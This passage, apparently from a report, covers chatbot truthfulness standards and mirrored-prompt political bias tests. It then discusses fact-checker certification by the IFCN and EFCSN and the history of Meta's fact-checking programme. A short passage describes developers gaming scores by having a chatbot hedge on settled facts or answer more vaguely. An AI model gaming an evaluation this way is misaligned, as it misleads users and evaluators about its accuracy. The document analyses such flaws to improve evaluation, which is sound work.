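They would even allow cautious dissent from settled facts. A chatbot could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They reason that a consensus can be wrong and that people need to hear alternatives to find that out.

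This is too lenient for some subjects. A voter who reads "It seems to me that you can vote without registering, though officials disagree" could lose the chance to vote, with no benefit to public debate. Evans and colleagues allow for different standards in different domains, and an arbiter could require plain, correct answers about voting procedures while leaving more room for dissent in science or economics.

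One drawback of the rule is that a chatbot might add caveats to everything, and users would learn to ignore them as they ignore terms of service. Evans and colleagues expect irritated users to choose chatbots that hedge less. Users who care about accuracy may also prefer unhedged answers, since a statement without caveats must be closer to the truth to pass.

But market pressure may not be enough, because under this rule a more cautious answer is always less likely to be marked as a negligent falsehood. A developer could improve its score by making its chatbot hedge about whether the Earth is round. The arbiter can counter this by also reporting how often each chatbot gives a plain, correct answer to settled questions.

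Another drawback is that a chatbot can mislead people with true statements. It could describe five real studies that found job losses and omit five that did not, and every sentence would pass. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their minds. Few users are likely to do this, but an evaluator can ask on their behalf. The evaluator can also list the main findings on each side before the test and record which ones the chatbot leaves out.

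### A strict standard beside a looser one

Evans and colleagues also suggest several standards of different strictness. They hope that a strict "impartial" standard, for systems that largely avoid controversial statements, would earn very high trust. A somewhat weaker standard could allow systems to discuss controversial matters as long as they avoided egregious untruths and added caveats where needed, though the public might trust it a little less.

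An arbiter could give an AI system one score on questions such as registration deadlines and another on questions such as the minimum wage, instead of a single overall score. An argument about economics would then be less likely to discredit the arbiter's verdicts on deadlines.

An arbiter that holds chatbots to a strict standard on "uncontroversial" facts must decide whether evolution is one. It should count a fact as uncontroversial when the evidence is settled, even if a large group objects. Otherwise, a party could remove any fact from the strict standard by attacking it, whether or not the objection had merit. Including evolution will make some people trust the strict score less, but the arbiter can reduce that loss of trust by showing how each chatbot's score changes when the facts that a party disputes are left out.

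The looser score needs some protection from quarrels over small inaccuracies. Evans and colleagues worry that, in a simple average, many half-truths could outweigh a clear lie. One remedy they mention is to calculate the seriousness of each falsehood as:

(1 − accuracy)^a

Here accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and a larger *a* gives more weight to the worst falsehoods. If *a* is 1, two half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one complete falsehood. If *a* is 3, each half-truth counts for only 0.125, so eight of them count as much as one complete falsehood. Disagreements about intermediate verdicts then have much less influence on the final score.

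### Mirrored questions

An arbiter can't mark an answer about values true or false, but it can check whether a chatbot treats both sides alike. The usual method is to ask mirrored questions, which frame the same issue in opposite ways, and compare the answers. For instance, a tester might ask for one essay in favour of the Democrats' health care policy and another in favour of the Republicans'. If the chatbot writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, or refuses one request, comparing the responses reveals unequal treatment that the tester couldn't see from either one alone.

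AI companies now test their own models in this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its method in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and a Claude model grades the answers on three measures:

- Even-handedness: whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example through caveats.
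- Refusals: whether the model declines to help.

In the 2025 results, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Scores have risen since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports scores of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 94.9% for Mythos 5 without the standing instructions that the consumer app adds. Most of the improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user of a position. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

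If the even-handedness score is the share of pairs that pass, Mythos 5.1 failed about 23 of the 1,350 pairs. The score doesn't show whether those failures were spread across both sides or all favoured one party, so a company should also publish the direction of each failure.

In October, Anthropic gave three newer Claude models a 99% score for even-handedness, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find how many prompt pairs Anthropic used, who or what graded them, or the margin of error. It ran its own 36 mirrored pairs on two of the models, and a judge model from outside Anthropic passed between 34 and 36 of them. Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm the 99% score, since even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

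OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. A grader model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models. Strongly charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

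OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. If the share of ChatGPT responses is similar, OpenAI's figure means that up to about one political response in 575 shows signs of bias. That rate is still low, but it is a fairer figure for someone who uses ChatGPT to follow an election.

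Prompts with opposite political framings are not always equivalent. In one of OpenAI's charged liberal prompts, the user asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. In the conservative counterpart, the user asks why the military isn't making the border safer. These questions make different factual assumptions, so a good chatbot might correct one more than the other. A tester who wants to isolate how a chatbot responds to political slant should change as little else as possible between the two versions.

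Neither company's test measures accuracy. A chatbot could get a perfect score for even-handedness while giving the outdated Pennsylvania ballot rule to both a voter worried about fraud and one worried about lost votes, if its answers were equally long and polite. A chatbot that agreed with both of NewsBench's opposite assertions about voter ID laws might also get a perfect score. OpenAI also left web search out of its test, although a chatbot can easily introduce a slant through the sources it finds.

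### Does neutrality reward false balance?

A test that rewards equal treatment may encourage false balance, which means presenting a weak claim as if it had the same support as a strong one. *Fact-checking, False Balance and ‘Fake News’* argues that journalists' reluctance to judge their sources has made it harder for them to separate fact from fiction.

The objection partly applies to Anthropic's test. Its even-handedness measure checks whether both answers offer similarly strong evidence. If someone asks for research supporting evolution and then for research supporting intelligent design, an accurate chatbot will offer much stronger evidence for evolution, and a grader who applied the measure literally would mark it down. The system card also treats a higher score for opposing perspectives as better regardless of topic, even though including them makes an answer about a settled fact worse.

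Anthropic says it wants Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to present multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, so it isn't asking for false balance. But because accuracy doesn't affect the three scores, a developer could raise them by making a model vaguer.

Developers also have a commercial reason to favour neutrality. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors found that users saw a left-leaning slant in popular models. They also found that more users trusted many of these models when a prompt made the answers more neutral. A more neutral answer may deserve the extra trust, but users could trust it just as readily if it left out an inconvenient fact.

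In *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Hall (2026) argues that a chatbot should present each side fairly when an issue is truly contested and be decisive when the evidence points overwhelmingly one way. Hall, who advises Forum AI, reports that some models go so far in giving all sides that users may be left with no clear idea of what is happening. The federal government's rules for buying AI likewise list truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as separate principles.

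An arbiter can therefore score accuracy and even treatment separately. If a chatbot gives both voters the correct Pennsylvania rule but lectures the one worried about fraud, it should get full marks for accuracy and a low mark for even treatment. If it politely gives both voters the old rule, the marks should be reversed.

Even treatment has to mean applying the same standard to both sides, which will not always produce answers of equal length or with equally strong evidence. On a settled question, the chatbot should give the same facts however the user frames it. On an uncertain one, it should express the same confidence whichever way the user leans. The arbiter should expect equally strong cases for both sides only on questions of value.

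The arbiter should also avoid combining the scores. In a simple average, a chatbot that scored 70% on accuracy and 98% on even treatment would tie with one that scored 84% on both, even though the first made nearly twice as many factual errors.

Separate scoring still depends on sorting the questions correctly. If an arbiter wrongly treats an uncertain question as settled, it will penalise a chatbot for appropriate caution and bias the accuracy score. It should therefore publish how it classified each question, with the evidence, and let outsiders challenge the classification as well as the verdict. Fixing the classification before it sees any answers also prevents it from moving questions between categories to help a favoured chatbot.

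## What do certification codes check, and what do they miss?

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) certifies fact-checkers worldwide, and the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) certifies those that focus on Europe. Both require fact-checkers to publish their methods and accept challenges. Their codes are fairly good at showing who runs and funds a fact-checker, but they do much less to establish whether its verdicts are right.

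### How the IFCN certifies a fact-checker

An applicant for certification by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) must be a legally registered organisation that regularly publishes non-partisan checks of public claims, and no state, party or politician may control its editorial work. It can take state money if the assessor finds a clear separation between the funding and the editing. According to *IFCN's Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020* (Orsek and Ozsoy, 2020), the applicant must have published at least one fact-check a week for six months, or for twelve months in a country that already has five signatories (certified organisations), and at least 75% of its checks must concern claims that could affect people's welfare.

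IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* then sets out five commitments:

- Non-partisanship: apply the same standard of evidence whoever made the claim, avoid concentrating unduly on one side, and support no party or policy.
- Sources: identify all significant evidence so that readers can repeat the work, and check each key point against more than one source where more than one exists.
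- Funding and organisation: name every source of 5% or more of revenue, and explain who has editorial control.
- Methodology: explain how the organisation selects and researches claims, and present the evidence on both sides.
- Corrections: publish a policy, follow it, and tell readers how to complain to the IFCN.

The commitments break down into 25 criteria, and the eligibility rules bring the total to 31.

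The applicant pays $200. An outside assessor, typically a journalism academic or media consultant who knows the country, compares the applicant's work and website with the criteria and recommends approval or rejection. The IFCN pays the assessor $350. Its advisory board then votes, and the applicant needs at least six votes in favour. A rejected applicant can appeal, or apply again and get a different assessor. Signatories renew every year, although those with five successful renewals now do so every two years.

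Most of the people who vote on applications are fact-checkers. In 2020 the board had 11 members from signatories and up to four independent members, who could not vote on applications. Board members abstain when their own organisation applies. Fact-checkers are well placed to recognise shoddy work, but they also have an interest in the field's reputation, and someone who already distrusts fact-checkers has little reason to be reassured by their votes.

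### The European code

More than 40 fact-checking organisations helped to draw up EFCSN's *Code of Standards* and approved it in 2022. The IFCN's signatories likewise voted on the last revision of their own code, as Poynter reported. The two codes require much the same conduct but differ in procedure:

| | IFCN | EFCSN |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | One | Two, neither knowing who the other is |
| Decision | At least six votes from the advisory board | Two-thirds of the governance body's voting members |
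| Renewal | Every year, or every two years after five renewals | Every two years |
| Funding that members must publish | Sources of 5% or more of revenue | Sources of over 5% of income, plus all income from online platforms and public funders |
| People whose claims are checked | Contact them for evidence where possible | Offer them a right of reply where appropriate and possible |
| Heaviest penalty | Removal from the list of signatories | Loss of membership and a ban on reapplying for three to five years |

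The EFCSN's two assessors work separately, so it could calculate how often they agree, as researchers do with fact-checkers' verdicts. The code does not require it to publish this figure. The IFCN could not calculate one from its ordinary reviews because each has only one assessor.

Some organisations hold both certificates. Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checker that the IFCN has assessed every year since 2018, changed its policies and procedures to comply with the European code as well, so certification evidently affects how organisations present their work.

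### Signatories and refusals

The IFCN reviewed 226 applications in 2024, 165 of them renewals, and certified 116, according to *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds* (2025). It had 182 signatories at the time. The total was still about 182 in February 2026, judging by a survey in IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), whose 141 respondents made up 77.5% of signatories. That total is roughly two-fifths of the 437 active projects in the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census*. The EFCSN has over 60 verified members, according to its *GlobalFact 2026 registration*.

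In 2024, the IFCN reviewed but did not certify 110 applications. Some of these may not have been refusals, because applicants can revise and resubmit, and the IFCN's published totals do not separate refusals from lapses or unfinished reviews. The clearest refusal figures are from 2020, when it accepted 81 applications and rejected more than 15, or about one in six of those it decided. Common reasons for rejection included a lack of legal registration, too few fact-checks, ties to a political party or the state, and inadequate sources.

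Even those figures are hard to interpret, because the IFCN advises applicants that partly meet the criteria and may follow up for months before it accepts them. A low refusal rate could mean that assessors are lenient, or that weak applicants improve before the vote.

The IFCN planned to carry out a full review of its code in 2025 and 2026 to consider generative AI, collaborative fact-checking and growing restrictions on civil society. It does not appear to have announced the outcome, and the code on its website still had 31 criteria in February 2026.

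### What an assessor can establish

Many criteria require a page on the applicant's website. An assessor can confirm in minutes that the page exists, but this doesn't show that its contents are true. The European code states that neither the assessors nor the governance body has the power to verify members' transparency statements. If a false statement is discovered, the EFCSN opens a sanctions procedure. A fact-checker with a secret donor could therefore keep its certificate until a journalist or a disgruntled employee revealed the donor.

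Assessors also look at the fact-checks themselves. In 2020 the IFCN was introducing random sampling of applicants' work, and an assessor who reads a sample closely may well notice a verdict that the evidence cannot support. But neither code requires anyone to research a claim again, count wrong verdicts, or find out whether a second checker would reach the same verdicts, and assessors could hardly do this for $350. Two signatories can publish opposite verdicts on the same claim and both remain in good standing.

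Complaints procedures generally don't review individual fact-checks either. Between April and December 2020 the IFCN received 167 complaints about 11 signatories, many from a single source about a single organisation. It considered 14 legitimate and opened no official investigation. Most of the complaints concerned individual fact-checks that signatories had made for Facebook, and Orsek and Ozsoy explain that the IFCN does not handle such disputes. The EFCSN will examine a complaint about a single publication only if it involves a significant breach of the code.

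Corrections are the closest thing either code has to a record of accuracy. *Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) examined the websites of 62 EFCSN members and found that 61 had a corrections policy. Between January 2024 and mid-October 2025, 42 members published 490 corrections and 19 published none. The typical member made fewer than one correction per 100 fact-checks. In a random sample of 299 corrections, only 18.7% changed a verdict or the basis for it. Most of the others added information or fixed minor mistakes, and 37.5% of the sample did not explain the cause.

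By a rough calculation, the typical member made substantial corrections to fewer than one in 500 of its fact-checks. This could mean that European fact-checkers are extremely accurate or that they leave most of their errors uncorrected. A member with a high correction rate may just be more candid about its mistakes. We would need an independent estimate of how many verdicts were wrong to interpret these figures.

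Openness can also be used against fact-checkers. In October 2026 Albanian media outlets used the published accounts of Faktoje, an EFCSN member, to question its independence, according to EFCSN's *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026). The EFCSN, which was defending its own member, says the outlets presented the figures without context. Brautović and colleagues report that fact-checkers have a similar worry about publishing corrections. If openness brings members only bad publicity, they will be less open, so codes should require all members to publish the same figures in the same format.

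### How assessors judge non-partisanship

A fact-checker must not concentrate "unduly" on one side, but neither code contains a number or formula for deciding what is undue, which leaves the hardest judgment to the assessor. The IFCN also wants signatories to choose claims mainly by reach and importance, and it warns against false balance.

Suppose 80 of a fact-checker's last 100 checks concerned the governing party. As with PolitiFact, an assessor could not tell from the count alone whether the fact-checker was hostile to the party or ministers dominated the news. The assessor would also need to know which claims the fact-checker passed over, and neither code requires fact-checkers to keep a list of those claims.

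Gehrke and Heinrich (2026), in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, interviewed 16 assessors and advisory board members from the two networks. They found that assessors sometimes face a "neutrality dilemma" and do not always evaluate applicants uniformly, even though they all work from a standard code. Interviewees also worried that fact-checkers had become dependent on large technology companies. Sixteen interviews cannot show how often two assessors would reach different conclusions about the same applicant. The networks could measure this fairly cheaply by sending some applications to extra assessors and comparing the results for each criterion.

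Assessors also vary in experience. One French assessor listed in IFCN's *Meet our external assessors* has reviewed 37 applications, while others have reviewed five or fewer.

Assessors can also have political views. The Dispatch's *Is a Trump Critic In Charge of Who Can Become a Facebook Fact-Checker?* examined reports about Margot Susca, an IFCN assessor who had made partisan comments in support of Hillary Clinton. Sky News had said she was in charge of appointing fact-checkers, but later corrected its article because the board makes that decision. The Dispatch disclosed that Susca had assessed its application. Her recommendations and comments are public, so a critic could check them for unequal treatment. Adding a second assessor with different politics would be a stronger safeguard than requiring assessors to have no opinions.

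### Three disputes over certificates

Disputes over three fact-checkers show how partisans use a certificate, or the lack of one.

In September 2018 the liberal site ThinkProgress said in a headline that Brett Kavanaugh, then a Supreme Court nominee, had said he would "kill" Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights. The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine and IFCN signatory, rated the article False because Kavanaugh had not said this. The article's author, Ian Millhiser, replied that the conclusion followed from Kavanaugh's own statements about how judges should identify constitutional rights. Liberals complained that a conservative magazine could now get a rival's argument suppressed on Facebook. The magazine's defenders thought it had simply fact-checked a false quotation.

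The certificate had qualified the magazine for this work, but it gave ThinkProgress no way to get a second opinion on the verdict. Separate verdicts would have helped, because the headline was false while the article's legal argument was a contestable prediction. (Kavanaugh did vote to overturn Roe in 2022. This bears out the prediction, though not the headline.)

The IFCN had already certified Check Your Fact, which belongs to the conservative Daily Caller, when Facebook made it a partner in April 2019. Critics on the left pointed to misleading stories in the Daily Caller itself and to its co-founder, the television host Tucker Carlson. Supporters answered that Check Your Fact had its own editorial staff and had met the same criteria as everyone else. Both sides could be right, because the IFCN had certified the fact-checking unit, not its owner. Since April 2020 the IFCN has also required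 a parent media company to follow an open corrections policy. Check Your Fact later portrayed Republicans more negatively than Democrats, which suggests that its critics relied too heavily on who owned it.

The third dispute began after RMIT FactLab, a fact-checking unit at a Melbourne university, let its IFCN certificate expire in December 2022 but continued to check posts for Meta. Australia was preparing for a referendum in October 2023 on the Voice, a proposed Indigenous advisory body to parliament. In August, Sky News Australia reported the lapse and accused FactLab of targeting the Voice's opponents, and Meta suspended the partnership. Many opponents took the lapse as confirmation of bias. RMIT defended its work and said that the renewal was in progress.

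The expiry date was not evidence for either side's view of FactLab's verdicts. It may not even have been good evidence of carelessness, because certificates lasted only a year and IFCN reviews took as long as ten months before the network rebuilt its process. The accusation about FactLab's choice of targets should have been answered separately, by comparing the claims it checked with those that circulated on each side. A public register that distinguished "renewal under review" from "failed" would at least have kept the expiry separate from that accusation.

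### Does a certificate raise public trust?

No published study appears to have tested whether certification makes people trust a fact-checker more. IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025) argues that it should, because the code upholds accuracy and transparency, which a Reuters Institute study found audiences care about most. This is reasonable, but people can value transparency without having heard of the code, and the code does not measure accuracy. Certification has a clearer effect on companies, since Meta has required it of its fact-checking partners.

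The disputes give some reason to doubt that a certificate would reassure partisans. The Weekly Standard's status as a signatory did not persuade ThinkProgress's supporters to accept its verdict, and the Daily Caller's critics were no more impressed by its certification. But people who complain in public are not typical readers, and a certificate might do more to reassure someone who has never heard of the fact-checker.

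Researchers could settle this by showing everyone the same verdict and randomly choosing half to also see the badge and a sentence explaining it. The effect is probably small, and they would need about 1,570 Republicans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations among Republicans. They should also attach the badge to some wrong verdicts, because a badge that made people believe wrong verdicts as readily as correct ones would do harm.

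### A code for AI evaluators

A code for organisations that test chatbots could reuse most of the existing rules on methods, ownership and party ties. It would also need to cover accuracy, which is easier to check in chatbot testing because an evaluator can save every answer it judged.

The certifier should run the outside recheck of a sample of verdicts, because an evaluator that drew its own sample could leave out its weakest verdicts. To keep the recheck blind, the certifier should remove the verdicts and the chatbots' names from the saved answers before giving them to two raters who work separately. A third rater should settle their disagreements.

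A simple random sample would contain too few of the verdicts that cause arguments. If an evaluator marks 8% of answers wrong, a random sample of 300 would include about 24 marked wrong. The certifier could instead draw 150 answers that the evaluator marked wrong and 150 that it marked correct, then weight the results to reflect how often the evaluator gives each verdict.

The certifier should publish error rates for both the "wrong" and the "correct" verdicts. Suppose 8% of verdicts are "wrong" and 92% are "correct", and the raters overturn 10% of the first group and 2% of the second. The overall error rate is then 0.08 × 10% + 0.92 × 2%, or about 2.6%, and about 70% of the errors are falsehoods that the evaluator missed. An evaluator that only reviewed complaints might never find those, because a company has no reason to complain about a falsehood that passed. The certifier should also report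 which party each mistaken verdict helped, and repeat the exercise for every major test, since last year's error rate may not hold for new questions and new raters.

**Payments from tested companies.** A 5% threshold is too high. An evaluator with $10 million in revenue could receive $400,000 from a company whose chatbot it ranks without listing that company as a major funder. The IFCN also requires fact-checkers to disclose relationships that could influence a particular check, but fact-checkers decide which ones qualify. The European rule on platform income is a better model. An AI evaluator should disclose payments of any size from companies it tests, along with free computing credits, special access and consulting fees paid to its staff. These disclosures should appear beside the scores.

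Each company should have a right of reply. Before publication, it should see the questions, its chatbot's answers, the verdicts and the evidence, and have perhaps ten working days to respond. It could submit evidence and have its reply published, but could not block a verdict. Because companies would have seen the questions, the evaluator would need new ones for its next test.

Replies could also favour companies with large legal and policy teams. If two chatbots each have 40 of 500 answers marked wrong, and one company gets ten of those verdicts reversed while the other never replies, the first chatbot's error rate falls from 8% to 6%. When a challenge succeeds, the evaluator should apply the same reasoning to every other chatbot's answer to that question. Voters and election officials should also be able to challenge verdicts, since a company will seldom object to one that favours its product.

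All this would cost far more than a review of policies. If two raters each spend 15 minutes per answer on 300 answers, they need 150 hours, or $9,000 at $60 an hour, not counting time spent settling disagreements. That is about 26 times what the IFCN pays an assessor. A small non-profit might struggle to afford it, so the certifier could set fees by revenue, or allow smaller samples and publish the wider margin of error.

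## What happened when platforms relied on fact-checkers?

IFCN certification mattered most to Facebook. In December 2016, after false stories had spread widely during the American presidential election, Facebook began sending suspicious posts to IFCN-certified fact-checkers and using their ratings to limit how many people saw each post. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, ended this programme in the United States in April 2025 but still runs it in many other countries.

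### From a suspicious post to a penalty

Lyons, then a Facebook product manager, explained in *Hard Questions* (2018) that software looked for posts that might be false, using signals such as users' reports and comments expressing disbelief. Fact-checkers chose which of these posts to review, and from 2018 they could also rate posts they found themselves. They researched the claim, rated the post and supplied an article setting out the evidence. Checking a single claim could take hours or days, and Meta sometimes showed a suspicious post to fewer people before anyone had reviewed it.

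According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the ratings had these effects in the programme's later years:

| Rating | Notice on the post | Effect on reach | Counts towards account penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or Altered | Yes | Sharp cut | Yes |
| Partly false | Yes | Smaller cut | No |
| Missing context | Yes | No general cut, but Meta stops recommending the post | No |
| Satire or True | No, though Facebook attaches the article | None | No |

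According to Lyons, a False rating in 2018 reduced an article's future views by more than 80% on average. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* notes that Meta has since softened its public language about these cuts and has not disclosed exactly how they work.

After a post was rated, Meta's software also looked for identical or nearly identical content and applied the same notice without another review. In the second half of 2024, Meta used about 150,000 fact-checking articles to label 27 million pieces of content on Facebook in the European Union, or roughly 180 per article. Meta generally did not label posts that made a similar claim in different words, because a small change in wording can make a false claim true.

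When accounts kept posting False or Altered content, Meta showed all their posts lower in people's feeds for 90 days, and pages and websites lost the ability to advertise or earn money, according to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* (2024). Facebook began lowering all posts from individual users who repeatedly shared such content in May 2021, according to its *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021).

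Meta did not enforce these rules consistently. The Social Science Research Council's *New Report* describes a study of 290 Facebook pages that Meta's partners had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. The study found that Meta had invited accounts with as many as 464 fact-checks to join a program that pays people for their posts. Some accounts received 30 False ratings before Meta paused their payments.

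Users could appeal by correcting the post or disputing the rating. Instagram's published rules allow them one request, which they should make within seven days. The request goes to the fact-checker or to Meta, and fact-checkers try to answer within three working days. Meta automatically rejects any request still waiting after 14 days. If several organisations rated the post, all of them must change their ratings before Meta lifts the penalty, and deleting the post doesn't remove the strike against the account. Fact-checkers could not help everyone who complained. Lead Stories, an American partner, says on its *Contact* page that only Facebook can remove a notice that Facebook's software has copied onto a user's post.

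Facebook did not send politicians' posts or advertisements to fact-checkers, though it planned to demote anything they shared that fact-checkers had already debunked. Nick Clegg, the company's head of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, defended this exemption in a speech, *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech* (2019). He argued that politicians' statements already receive more scrutiny than almost any others, and that the public would not accept a private company as "self-appointed referee" of what politicians say.

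Clegg had good reason to worry about a company having that much power over political speech, but a company can attach a fact-check to a politician's post without hiding it. The exemption also treated the same claim differently depending on who made it. If a voter repeated a senator's falsehood in their own words, the platform could show the voter's post to fewer people, but not the senator's.

### What fact-checkers decided and what Meta decided

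Fact-checkers chose which eligible posts to examine, judged the evidence and picked the rating. Meta decided which posts were eligible, defined the ratings and set the penalty for each, although its *Content ratings fact-checkers use* states that it did not change the ratings fact-checkers gave. Fact-checkers could not remove posts. Full Fact, a British partner, tells users in *How we suggest people on Facebook and Instagram correct posts* that it only rates accuracy.

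In practice the two roles were harder to separate, because fact-checkers knew what each rating would lead to. Under Meta's definitions, a post that miscalculated the cost of a government programme was Partly false, while a claim that nobody could consider an interpretation of real events was False. Of the two ratings, only False counted as a strike. The comparisons of PolitiFact and the Washington Post showed that fact-checkers often disagree about how false a claim is, so two competent partners could easily have imposed different penalties on the same post.

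### How much fact-checkers came to depend on Meta

Meta spent more than $100 million from 2016 to 2022 on programmes supporting its fact-checking efforts, according to the Reuters Institute's *Amid war, vicious attacks and political turmoil, global fact-checkers fear the impact*. That averages about $17 million a year and may include grants as well as payments for ratings. In early 2025, nearly 160 fact-checking projects were in Meta's fact-checking programme, about a third of the world's active projects, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census*.

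The IFCN surveys its signatories every year about the previous year's income. The 2022 figures come from Poynter (2023), and the later ones from the IFCN's reports on 2024 and 2025:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of revenue from Meta's programme | 45.2% | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share from grants | 29% | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Average share from TikTok's programme | not given | 11.9% | 5.1% |
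| Organisations taking part in Meta's programme | not given | 61.4% | 56.2% |

The average for each source probably leaves out many organisations that received nothing from it, because the shares for all sources add up to 172% in the 2024 survey and 128% in the 2025 survey. The 45.5% for 2024 should therefore not be read as Meta's share of all fact-checkers' income. The Duke Reporters' Lab likewise describes the figure of about 45% as an average among participants. If the IFCN's respondents treated zeros differently in the two years, some of the fall to 34.3% may not be real.

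According to the survey, about half of the organisations that received money from the programme in 2024 got at least 50% of their revenue from it, and some got nearly all. In 2025, 38% of participants still got more than half of their revenue from Meta.

Outsiders often cannot find out how much Meta paid a particular fact-checker. Several fact-checkers told the Reuters Institute that they had signed non-disclosure agreements with Meta, and those that answered said 20% to 30% of their budgets came from the company. Readers need this figure to judge how easily a client could put pressure on a fact-checker.

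Meta also funded the IFCN, which certified its fact-checking partners. Fox News' *Meta fact-checkers set to lose revenue, may shut down after Zuckerberg’s pivot* reports a $1 million grant to the IFCN for work on climate misinformation, part of which went to other organisations. There is no sign that the grant affected any certification, but Meta relied on the IFCN to vouch for its partners' independence while funding both the IFCN and the partners.

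### The end of the American programme

On 7 January 2025, about two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Mark Zuckerberg announced in a video that Meta would stop using fact-checkers in the United States. *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025) presented the announcement as a return to free expression. In the video, Zuckerberg said that governments and established media had pushed for more and more censorship, and that fact-checkers were politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created.

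Fact-checkers replied that he had blamed them for Meta's own decisions. Neil Brown, president of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, said that fact-checkers "never censored anything" and that Meta "always held the cards" (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025, *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*). PolitiFact had been one of the original partners, so its reporters were covering their own employer's loss of a contract. Meta's published rules state that fact-checkers do not remove posts, accounts or pages, which supports the fact-checkers' main point.

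Zuckerberg had also complained that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. That complaint applies more to Meta's automated moderation than to its fact-checking, and cancelling PolitiFact's contract would not have restored posts that Meta removed under its own rules. In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of posts a day under those rules, and it estimated that about 20% of the removals might have been mistakes, according to *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn*, from the Polish news site XYZ.

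Cutting a post's reach can still partly silence people, even if the post stays up. A small publisher whose article loses 80% of its future views has a real grievance, which Brown's reply does not address. Zuckerberg could fairly have said that Meta restricted speech based on fact-checkers' ratings.

Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States ended on Monday 7 April 2025. Blaze Media's *Meta officially ending 'fact-checking'* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, as saying it would be "officially over" by that afternoon. In that day's update to its penalty rules, Meta said it would stop demoting fact-checked posts for people in the United States, with a possible exception for some hoaxes, and would stop giving strikes to American accounts. It replaced the programme with Community Notes, which users write and rate and which do not reduce a post's reach.

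### What remains in other countries

Meta renewed many of its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States until the end of 2026, often for significantly less money, according to Indicator. The programme is still large in Europe. Mündges (2026) notes in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that Meta applied fact-checking labels to 49.3 million pieces of content in the EU during 2025, a rate fairly close to that of late 2024. Mündges coordinates the European fact-checkers' network, but the figure comes from Meta's own reports.

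Latin America may be next to lose the programme. On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries and said it hoped notes would end the need for fact-checkers, though it gave no date. Fact-checking will continue during the test, and users will not see notes. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation, urged it not to treat notes as a direct replacement, in part because they often rely on fact-checkers' work. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) is a story from AFP, a news agency that is also one of Meta's fact-checking partners.

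The American withdrawal also affected users in other countries. Meta discourages its fact-checking partners from rating posts by foreign publishers, and readers abroad do not see notes written by American users. A false story from an American publisher can therefore reach Facebook users in Spain without a fact-check or a note, as Mündges points out.

Losing Meta's money hurt many organisations but closed few of them. In the IFCN's survey for 2025, 45.3% of organisations reported a fall in revenue and 38.3% had cut full-time staff, compared with 14.9% that had cut staff the year before. The share that checked claims about climate science fell from about three-quarters to 55.5%. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing after it lost its income from both Meta and TikTok, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab. The Dispatch, a conservative American site, had promised to carry on without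 Meta, but it added only one article to its fact-checking section between October 2025 and June 2026. Its editor hopes to restart the work.

Even so, the number of active projects worldwide fell by only about 4% in the year to June 2026. Meta contributed to the losses, but so did the American government, which ended its foreign aid agency, USAID, in the same year and so reduced media funding in many countries.

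### Google and the European commitments

Google relied on fact-checkers more loosely. If a publisher added a standard piece of code called ClaimReview to a fact-check, Google could show the claim and the verdict in its search results. Google's *Find fact checks in search results* says that an algorithm had to rate the publisher as trustworthy, and that the article had to show its sources and how it reached its conclusion. Google said it did not endorse any of the fact-checks. About 60% of the IFCN's respondents used ClaimReview in 2024.

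In June 2025 Google announced that it would stop showing summaries of fact-checks in search results, along with several unrelated features that it said people seldom used. Fact-checkers lost a way to reach people who were already looking up a claim.

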